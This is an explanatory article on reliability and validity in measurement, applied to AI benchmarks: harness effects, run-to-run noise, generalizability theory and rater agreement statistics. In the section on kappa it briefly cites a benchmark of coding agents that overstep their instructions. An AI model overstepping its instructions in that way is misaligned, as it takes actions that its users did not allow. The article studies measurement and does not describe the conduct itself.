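# Reliability and Validity Evidence for Measurement Instruments, from Psychological Tests to AI Benchmarks

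## What is a measurement instrument, and what do reliability and validity mean?

People use scores from psychological tests, school examinations, rating scales and AI benchmarks to make claims about properties they cannot see. A teacher takes a reading score as a sign of how well a child understands stories. An AI company takes a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, as a sign of what the model can do. Evidence of reliability and validity helps people judge such claims. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation or use of the scores.

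Suppose a language model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, and its developer concludes that it reasons well. That conclusion extends beyond the 500 questions to other questions, other formats and whatever people will ask the model next year. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, separates two generalizations in this conclusion. The first is from the 500 questions to more questions of the same sort. Ordinary statistics can handle this one. If the 500 are a random sample, the 86% score has a margin of error of about three points either way. The second is from questions of that sort to reasoning itself, and a larger sample doesn't help justify it. The chapter gives a hypothetical example of a coding benchmark whose makers took the items from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change from one run to the next, but the top models are exactly the ones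 whose training data included the site, so their scores are repeatable but come from memory.

### Constructs and instruments

A construct is a property that a test's designers want to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Reasoning skill is one example, and socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, is a more familiar one. Operationalization is the step from a defined construct to a concrete procedure for measuring it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses socioeconomic status to show how many assumptions even a crude operationalization contains.

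The crudest version uses income as a stand-in for status. It needs an assumption about how status relates to income. The simplest is that they are equal, *s* = *i*, but a researcher could just as well assume that *i* = 4*s*², or that incomes scatter randomly around status. It also needs an assumption about how a person's real income relates to their recorded income, and the simplest is that the record contains no error. Under the two simplest assumptions, a person's status equals their recorded income.

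Either assumption can fail while the other holds. An artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than her income suggests, however accurately someone records that income. The record can also be wrong even when everyone agrees on what income means. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a rolling one-month window. A person earning £1,000 a month who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

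An instrument is the procedure that results from operationalization. It includes everything that goes into producing a score: the items (single questions or tasks), the instructions, the scoring rule and the method of aggregation. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI tend to move too quickly from a loose idea to a dataset, without first writing down an explicit definition. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, defined stereotypes without specifying whether a factually true generalization about a group counts. The crowdworkers who helped build them therefore had to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, ideas.

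### One model, two harnesses

An AI benchmark has at least five parts: the items, the prompt, the harness, the grader and the aggregation rule. The prompt is the text that puts an item to the model and explains how to answer. The harness is the software that presents the items, gives the model any tools and collects its answers. The grader marks the answers and may be an answer key, a program, a person or an LLM judge (a large language model that grades other models' outputs). The aggregation rule turns the marks into one number. Changing any of these parts can change the score even if the model stays the same.

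ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its scoring compares the number of actions a model needs with the number human players needed. On 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, produced both results and explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that earlier work stays available.

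The two headline runs also used different settings for how much the model reasons, so comparing them doesn't quite isolate the effect of the harness. At the "max" setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness; at "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The harness alone therefore accounts for a gap of 36 to 45 points at those settings. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard one.

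OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran these tests itself and has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with them.

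The right score depends on the claim. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Someone choosing a product may care more about the Provider Adapter score, but it is a mistake to compare one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, a smaller but still very large improvement.

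### Random error and systematic error

Scores vary even when nobody touches the instrument. Classical test theory, the usual starting point for thinking about this, writes an observed score as

*X* = *T* + *E*

where *X* is the score on one occasion, *T* is the true score and *E* is random error. The main American reference on testing is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Its joint publishers are the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). In the *Standards*, AERA, APA and NCME describe the true score as the hypothetical average over an infinite number of repetitions of the testing procedure. It follows that *E* averages zero. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) gives the same picture from the other side: the score a person happens to get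 is one draw from all the scores that person might have got on equivalent versions of the test. A model with a true score of 430 might get 424 on Monday, 433 on Tuesday and 431 on Wednesday. Reliability concerns this scatter.

The name "true score" is misleading because *T* is specific to the measurement procedure and can include its biases. Suppose the 500 questions are multiple-choice, option A is correct more often than it should be, and the model tends to choose A when it is unsure, which earns it 20 extra marks on every run. Those marks are part of *T* because they don't average out over repeated runs. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory* explains that any influence that persists across repetitions becomes part of the true score, and that high reliability does not remove it.

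To see the problem, *T* has to come apart. Stanford AIMS Lab writes a model's response to a single item as

*Y* = *λθ* + *γN* + *z*

Here *θ* is the model's level on the construct and *N* is an unwanted influence, such as the preference for option A. The weights *λ* and *γ* are how strongly each affects the item score, and *z* is whatever is specific to that item. Adding items shrinks the effect of *z*, but not that of *N* if many items share it. If testers know about *N*, they can often deal with it, in this case by shuffling the answer options. Otherwise, they cannot separate it from *θ* with one benchmark alone. If some models prefer option A while others do not, the ranking will be wrong as well as the level.

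Systematic differences like these, which come from something other than the construct, are called construct-irrelevant variance. An instrument can also fail by leaving out part of the construct, which is called construct underrepresentation. AERA, APA and NCME give the example of an anxiety test that measures only physiological reactions, not emotions or thoughts.

Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias. When a person repeatedly measures someone's height with a ruler, the small errors go in both directions, and the average of the measurements approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average of a million profiles would be very precise but wrong. Self-reported heights can be checked with a tape measure, but reasoning and socioeconomic status can't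 be measured directly, so evidence for the validity of their measures has to be indirect.

Much of the evidence for reliability and validity consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two sets of scores plotted against each other lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie on a falling one, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it equals 1 whenever two benchmarks put the same models in the same order, regardless of the gaps between their scores. Adding 20 marks to everyone's score changes neither coefficient, which is one reason a high correlation doesn't prove that the scores are right.

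### Where the nine kinds of evidence come from

The American Psychological Association published its first recommendations on tests in 1954, which distinguished four types of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity concern how a test compares with a criterion, an outcome or measure outside the test. The criterion comes later than the test for predictive validity and at about the same time for concurrent validity. Content validity concerns whether the items are a proper sample of the material. Construct validity was the new idea, and Cronbach and Meehl, two of the psychologists involved, wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) to explain it.

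Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the aim is to predict sweating, it is enough to report the coefficient and the conditions of the study. But someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that the scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The last result counts against ambition. No single coefficient is decisive, but together they fit anxiety much better than ambition.

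For a time, testers tended to match one type of evidence to one type of test, such as content validity for school achievement tests. Shepard (2016) traces the rejection of that habit to reforms that began in the 1970s. The psychologist Samuel Messick then argued for a single concept of validity, and controversially included the consequences of using a test in it. The 2014 edition of the *Standards* (AERA, APA and NCME) also treats validity as a single concept. It refers to types of validity *evidence*, avoids older names such as "content validity", and calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect unless a particular interpretation and use are specified. Bandalos (2018) notes in *Validity* that no definition satisfies everyone in the continuing debate.

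Computing researchers still use the older names. Jacobs and Wallach took seven from political science, education and psychology (face, content, convergent, discriminant, predictive, hypothesis and consequential validity) and used them to examine systems that score teachers, defendants and patients. Wallach and colleagues applied the same seven to generative AI, with text that demeans social groups as their running example, and called them lenses. Each lens is a kind of question about validity, together with the kind of evidence that answers it, so the names need not imply seven separate validities.

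Jacobs and Wallach included only one kind of reliability, test-retest. They left out inter-rater reliability, the agreement between raters, as less relevant to quantitative methods. That omission is hard to defend for AI benchmarks, because people and LLM judges do so much of the grading. Adding inter-rater reliability brings the list to nine.

Other sources classify reliability and validity differently. Stanford AIMS Lab uses five headings: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity. Convergent and discriminant evidence both fall under "construct", while "external" covers whether results hold in other languages, settings or periods. Livingston's *Test Reliability* (2018) includes consistency across different editions of a test alongside consistency across occasions and raters. The *Standards* have a separate category for response processes, such as whether students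 taking a mathematics test are reasoning or following a memorized routine. Response processes have no row of their own among the nine.

| Kind of evidence | Question asked | Typical evidence | One thing it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the same subject get the same result on another occasion? | Scores from repeated sittings or runs | Whether a stable score reflects the construct |
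| Inter-rater reliability | Do different raters give the same work the same score? | Agreement between people or LLM judges who mark the same answers | Whether raters who agree are right |
| Face validity | Do the instrument and its scores look reasonable? | Opinions of experts, users and people whom the scores affect | Whether a plausible item depends on the construct |
| Content validity | Does the instrument cover the construct, and only that? | Expert review of items and scoring against a written definition | How subjects actually arrive at their answers |
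| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other measures of the same construct? | Correlations with established instruments | Whether both instruments share a flaw |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores differ from measures of other constructs? | Weaker correlations with those measures | What the scores do measure |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict a criterion outside the test? | Correlations between scores and later or external outcomes | Why the prediction works |
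| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores behave as theory says they should? | Tests of expected group differences or relationships | Whether theory or instrument is at fault when a test fails |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? | Studies of effects on people, institutions and developers | Whether the scores are accurate |

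## Does the instrument give the same result when it is used again?

The most direct check on reliability is the test-retest design, which gives the same group a test twice and correlates the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means the people who did well at the first sitting also did well at the second. The correlation isolates random error only if true scores stay the same between sittings, which depends on the length of the interval.

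Suppose students take the same vocabulary test on Monday and on Tuesday. Many will remember Monday's answers, including the wrong ones, and repeat them, so the test will look more reliable than it is. If the second sitting comes a year later, the students will have learned new words, some many more than others. The correlation between the two sets of scores then falls even if the test has no random error. A good interval is long enough for people to forget the items and short enough for the construct to stay the same, which might mean months for adult vocabulary but only hours for mood. Using a second version of the test reduces the memory problem, but any difference between the versions then counts as error too. Testers also need to compare the averages, since the correlation can't show whether practice raised everyone's score.

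An AI model normally retains no memory of earlier runs, so evaluators can repeat a benchmark within minutes. However, the test items may enter the training data of the model's next version. A company may also alter a model without changing its name, so a different score can reflect a real change in the model. Teacher-effectiveness scores that vary from year to year are hard to interpret for a similar reason, since the teaching may have changed too.

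### The reliability ratio and the standard error

Classical test theory defines reliability as a ratio of variances. A variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If random errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances add up, so

reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

The numerator is the variance between subjects, and the denominator is the total variance. A reliability of 0.9 means that 90% of the variation in observed scores comes from lasting differences between subjects. The test-retest correlation estimates this ratio. If the errors at the two sittings are unrelated, the sittings share only the true scores, so the covariance of the two sets of scores equals Var(*T*). The correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which here is Var(*X*).

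The standard error of measurement turns the ratio into an error bar for a single score:

standard error of measurement = SD(*X*) × √(1 − reliability)

The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of *E*, the scatter that one subject's scores would show over many repetitions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a benchmark on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error is then about 1.6 points, and a 95% interval around one model's score extends about 3.2 points either way. The margin for the difference between two models' scores is √2 times as large, or about 4.5 points, because both scores contain noise and the variances add.

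### Twenty-three runs of one benchmark

Real benchmarks can be much noisier than that. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, audited four benchmarks of tool-calling, a model's use of outside software such as databases and calendars. They ran one of them, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same model and settings. The model passed 55 of the 95 tasks (57.9%) in its worst run and 73 (76.8%) in its best. The mean was 69.4% and the standard deviation 5.4 percentage points.

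If two models each take this benchmark once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points. A gap has to be 1.96 times that, about 15 points, to exceed run noise at the 95% level. If each model's score is the average of four runs, the standard deviation halves and a gap of about 7.5 points is enough.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that both models are equally noisy and that the noise is roughly bell-shaped. The standard deviation of 5.4 points is also an estimate from only 23 runs. The real value could plausibly be between 4.2 and 7.6 points, which puts the threshold for single runs between 12 and 21 points.

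The noise comes from the grader as well as the model. For every task in every run, LiveMCPBench's default scorer uses one LLM call to write a new list of criteria and another to apply them, so two runs can judge the same behavior by different standards. Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't rescore a fixed set of transcripts, which would have shown how repeatable the LLM judge is by itself. If the results on the 95 tasks were independent, the standard deviation at this average pass rate could be at most 4.7 points. The observed value is higher, which suggests that something may have affected many tasks at once, such as a stricter judge or a server problem in some runs, although the excess could also be due to chance.

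Other benchmarks are steadier. *AgentLens* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of one configuration with a mean of 67.28 on a 100-point index and a standard deviation of 0.94. At that noise level, a gap of 2.6 points between single runs would be enough to suggest a real difference, although five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Results on individual scenarios were less consistent than the total score. Of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16.

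### A wide field and a close race

Reliability depends on how much the models' true scores vary as well as on the noise. If the noise is the 5.4 points from LiveMCPBench and the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, reliability is 225 / (225 + 29), or about 0.89. If the evaluator keeps only the leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, reliability falls to 16 / (16 + 29), or about 0.35, although the instrument and its noise are unchanged. The instrument can separate strong models from weak ones but is close to useless for ranking the leaders, so a high coefficient from a mixed group doesn't show that the ranking at the top is reliable.

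Averaging repeated measurements improves reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* equivalent measurements, each with reliability *ρ*, as *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). If one run has a reliability of 0.35, averaging four runs raises it to 0.69, and reaching 0.9 takes 17 runs. The same formula applies to lengthening a test, provided the new items are like the old ones. Stanford AIMS Lab calculates that a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200.

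Saturation is an extreme case of a close race. As the best models approach the maximum score, the noise in their scores shrinks, but the differences between them shrink faster. Stanford AIMS Lab expresses this with a reliability that depends on ability:

reliability at a given ability = 1 − 1 / (*I* × *σ*²)

where *σ*² is the variance of ability across models and *I* is the information the test provides at that level. To get *I*, take a model's chance *P* of answering each item correctly and add up *P*(1 − *P*) over all the items. Suppose a test has 100 equally hard questions, and ability, measured in log-odds of a correct answer, has a variance of 1. For a model that gets 70% right, *I* is 21 and reliability 0.95. At 98%, *I* is about 2 and reliability 0.49. At 99%, reliability is gone. The coefficient for the whole field can stay high throughout, because the weaker models are still far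 apart.

### Where the variation comes from

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally choose each token partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token and so give the same output for the same prompt, but models on companies' servers often don't. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, using three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

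Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, looked for why results vary between runs. They ran each configuration 30 times on six tasks, varying either the model or the strategy, meaning the procedure that directs the model's reasoning (for example, by having it search through several partial solutions). For some of the strategies, they set the temperature to 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Results varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more, so random choice of tokens can't be the main explanation. They suggest that the variation comes from the way servers batch requests, other infrastructure effects and randomness within the strategies, but they didn't test these explanations.

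Repeating a run with the same prompt won't show how much the wording affects the score. When Potatmitis and colleagues improved the prompts and the software that extracts answers, average scores rose but the run-to-run spread hardly changed. An awkward prompt can lower a model's score by the same few points in every run, so evaluators have to vary the wording to detect the effect.

Scores can change between runs because of noise, but also because a provider has updated the model without announcing it. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks once a day from 17 to 31 August 2026, and the top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, frequently swapped places. In a July trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance seemed to worsen within days, and OpenAI then announced that it had changed the model. The paper also cites an earlier study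 in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, a drop that is hard to attribute to noise. The August swaps could have either cause, because one run a day can't distinguish a changed model from an unlucky run. Running the tasks several times a day would solve this, since an update should shift all the later scores together.

### Dividing up the variation

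Generalizability theory separates these sources of error, which classical test theory combines into the single term *E*. In a G-study, an evaluator deliberately varies several conditions, such as items, runs, prompts and raters, and uses analysis of variance to estimate how much each contributes to the variation in scores. The evaluator then uses these estimates in a D-study to plan how many items, runs or raters the next evaluation needs.

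For models that answer *n* items in each of *r* runs, the generalizability coefficient is

*G* = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × item)/*n* + *V*(model × run)/*r* + *V*(rest)/(*nr*)]

where each *V* is a variance. *V*(model) is the signal. *V*(model × item) is large when models do unusually well or badly on particular items, perhaps because one of them memorized some answers. *V*(model × run) represents good and bad runs that affect one model's whole score. Extra items shrink the second term in the denominator but not the third, and extra runs do the reverse. If each model answers each item only once, the analysis can't tell a peculiar strength from a lucky guess, so a G-study needs at least some repetition.

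The method comes from educational testing, where the consistency of scores can depend on who takes the test. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes earlier work on automated essay scoring in which struggling writers needed more tasks or more ratings than other children to get acceptably reliable scores.

In *ReasonBENCH*, shifts that affected a whole run accounted for only about 1% of the variance in item scores, but reruns still matter. About a quarter of the variance remained after Potatmitis and colleagues had allowed for the benchmark, the system, the item and each system's record on each item, and much of it presumably comes from single answers that flip from run to run. These flips average out only when the test is long.

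The choice of benchmark may be a larger problem than runs or items. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around the model), and treats the benchmark as one of the conditions. It estimates *G* at 0.25, and 59% of the random variance came from models ranking differently on different benchmarks. On that estimate, a model's average over these tests is a poor guide to how it would rank on other safety tests. But the study had only a few models, and the 95% interval for *G* runs from 0 to 0.88, so the data are compatible with anything from no reliability to quite good reliability.

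### How many runs are enough?

An AI model's Codeforces rating can vary widely from one run to the next. Codeforces is a website for programming contests that rates participants on an Elo scale, like chess players, and AI developers report such ratings for their models. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, built an offline version from 37 contests with 260 problems. To measure run-to-run variation, they ran five models through eight of the contests three times. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third. The first and third averages differ by 349 points, a gap that gives the higher-rated player an 88% chance of winning on the Elo scale. Kimi K2's averages stayed within 29 points of each other. In one hard contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating by 1,348 points.

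More runs would make these averages more stable, but they wouldn't remove the effect of choices the evaluator makes in advance. Codeforces penalizes failed submissions that come before a correct one. When a model generates several solutions, the evaluator has to decide which to submit first, and this order changed one model's rating in one contest by as much as 394 points. A developer who always submits the correct solution first will get a consistently inflated rating. The choice of contests mattered even more. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122. Zheng and colleagues also note that the reported rating for the same version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 2,029 to 1,530. Readers can't make much use of either rating without knowing the contests, the submission order and the number of runs.

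Once those choices are fixed, the number of runs needed depends on the gap the evaluator wants to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. By a standard rule of thumb, about 16 × (*s*/*d*)² runs of each model give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of *d* at the 95% level, where *s* is the standard deviation of single runs. With *s* at 1.5 points, the rule also gives 9 and 36. On LiveMCPBench, where *s* is 5.4 points, even a 5-point gap would take 19 runs of each model.

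Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, recommend far fewer runs, with two as a default. They gave eight models 105 mathematics problems three times, in English and Spanish and with two kinds of prompt. In 10 of 12 slices of the data, a single run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three runs combined. Two runs removed about 83% of these reversals. This is weak evidence for their default because the combined ranking already contains the runs they compare with it, so agreement was bound to improve as they added runs. Their error figures are also puzzling, since they say the standard error falls roughly with the square root of the number of runs, which would mean a 42% reduction from one run to three, but they report 5%.

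The better question is what the runs are supposed to generalize to. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs each. They write the variance of a model's score as

Var(score) = (*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of problems and *R* the number of runs. *B* is how much the model's chance of success differs between problems, and *W* is the average run-to-run variance on a single problem. More runs reduce only *W*/*R*. If the claim is about new problems of the same kind, *B* remains however often the evaluator repeats the test. Even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model passed a problem in all five runs or failed it in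 all five 80% of the time, which left repetition little to average out.

If the claim is only about these 99 problems, *B* drops out of the formula. The error variance is then *W*/(*NR*), so four runs give an interval half as wide as one run does. Treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results gives the wrong interval for either claim. The interval is about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, the order was uncertain for 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors in the ranking.

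Zhou and colleagues recommend using two or three runs to estimate *B* and *W*, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems. This is sensible for programming tasks with an automatic grader, though they tested only one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and *W* would probably be larger at higher temperatures. Two or three runs can estimate *W* because each problem's results can be compared across runs. But so few runs provide very little information about disturbances that affect a whole run, such as those that may have affected LiveMCPBench. A pilot with more runs is safer when the instrument includes an LLM judge or a live server.

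### What noise does to correlations

Unreliability weakens every correlation between tests. Let *X* and *Y* be scores on two tests, each made up of a true score and an error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance of *X* and *Y*, which is the same as the covariance of the true scores. They do add to the spread of each test. Since reliability is Var(*T*)/Var(*X*), the standard deviation of *X* is that of its true score divided by the square root of its reliability, and likewise for *Y*. Dividing the covariance by these larger standard deviations gives the attenuation formula:

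observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *X* × reliability of *Y*)

If two constructs correlate 0.8 and their tests have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.42, or 0.52. Someone who expected 0.8 might wrongly conclude that the tests measure rather different things. Unreliability lowers correlations much more among leading models. Two benchmarks with reliabilities of 0.35 would correlate only 0.35 on single runs, even if their true scores correlated perfectly.

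Researchers can estimate the correlation between true scores by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but the result is only as good as the reliability estimates. The formula also fails when the errors in the two measures are related. If the same erratic LLM judge scores both benchmarks in one session and grades a model leniently, the model's score rises on both, and the observed correlation can be too high instead of too low.

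### Stable and wrong

A bad grader can easily give the same result every time. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a task from τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests, where a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The grading program searched the reply for "1628", a total that includes the canceled flights, and failed the agent. In another task, the user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without starting the return, and the program passed the agent because the database was unchanged, which was the expected state.

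A program like this gives the same transcript the same mark every time, so rerunning it would not expose its errors. Experts who read the transcripts disagreed with the official mark on 11 of 112 tasks in τ²-Bench and 40 of 200 in BFCL, another audited benchmark that grades by fixed rules.

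## Do different raters give the same score?

The answers on many benchmarks are essays, conversations or medical advice, which a fixed program can't grade. People or LLM judges have to grade them, so the scores also depend on inter-rater reliability, the agreement between graders.

Jacobs and Wallach omit inter-rater reliability on the grounds that it matters less for quantitative methods. That reason fits the systems they examined, which calculate scores by formula. For example, a value-added model computes a teacher's score from changes in students' test results, so two people who run it on the same records get the same number. But AI benchmarks often rely on raters to assign marks, and sometimes to decide which items belong in the test.

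### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers that both raters mark the same. It can mislead because raters can often agree by chance. If each passes 90% of answers at random, they will both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *P*ₒ be the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each mark. The raters beat chance by *P*ₒ − *P*ₑ, and the most they could have beaten it by is 1 − *P*ₑ. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

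*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. Here are two sets of 100 answers, each with 90% raw agreement:

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both raters fail | 45 | 5 |
| Only rater A passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B passes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
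| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the balanced set, each rater passes half of the answers, so *P*ₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each rater passes 90%, so *P*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

### What a low kappa means when one mark is rare

The drop from 0.80 to 0.44 is the prevalence effect and doesn't show that the second pair of raters is more careless. Suppose two raters each misjudge about 5.3% of answers, independently of each other and regardless of whether the answer is good. They will agree 90% of the time on any set. If half of the answers are bad, the expected counts match the balanced set, and if about 5% are bad, they match the lopsided set. Kappa falls because the errors stay the same while the real differences shrink, which is also why reliability falls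 among leading models.

The low value still matters, because each rater in the lopsided set failed 10 answers and only five were the same. If raters fail answers for giving dangerous advice, each rater would miss half of the answers the other flags.

Kappa can fall much further when one mark is very rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, an LLM judge and human annotators had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two others that hardly ever occurred. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly zero on sets where one annotator gave every item the same mark. Kappa is zero in such cases because the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. If rater A passes everything and rater B passes 95%, both are 0.95.

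A low kappa can reflect real disagreement, even when raters give most answers the same label. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three LLMs labeled nearly every answer "false" in one category, so they agreed often. But they disagreed about which answers were the exceptions, so their labels were unreliable for finding those answers.

Some researchers replace kappa when the marks are lopsided. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement together with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For two categories, PABAK is 2*P*ₒ − 1, which is 0.80 for both sets above. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.80 for the balanced set and 0.88 for the lopsided one. To see how poorly the raters agreed on failures, we have to calculate agreement separately for each mark. In the lopsided set, when one rater gave a pass,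 the other did too 94% of the time, but when one gave a fail, the other agreed only 50% of the time.

Publishing the full counts is even better, because readers can check the coefficient. For *MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026), a benchmark of AI research agents, three annotators judged whether sample tasks were legitimate and whether they required a web search. They were unanimous on 82% to 86% of tasks, and a majority accepted 90% to 94%. If those figures describe the same yes-or-no decisions, kappa could hardly exceed 0.55, but the reported values range from 0.74 to 0.83.

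### Other coefficients, and what counts as good

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and unordered categories. On a five-point scale, it counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, either in proportion to the distance between the scores (linear weights) or to the square of that distance (quadratic weights). With quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters but also ignores the order of the categories.

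Krippendorff's alpha, a more flexible measure, is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The Stanford AIMS Lab explains that alpha works with any number of raters, ordered or unordered marks, and missing ratings. It therefore suits large annotation projects where each person grades only some of the answers.

Researchers usually measure agreement on numerical ratings with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It has several versions. If a judge always gives one point less than a human grader, the version for consistency is a perfect 1, while the version for absolute agreement is lower. Consistency is enough for ranking answers, but absolute agreement is necessary if answers need a certain mark to pass. Researchers should also specify whether the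 coefficient describes a single rating or the average of several, since averages are more reliable.

None of these choices removes the prevalence effect. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests systems that extract legal reasoning from court decisions, found that weighted kappa became unstable on scales where nearly every answer got the same rating. On a count whose values were well spread out, weighted kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

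Labels for levels of agreement between raters are conventions. *AdversaBench* (2026) calls a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 "moderate", while *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) calls the same range "substantial". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that field trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5 used the label "very good" for this range.

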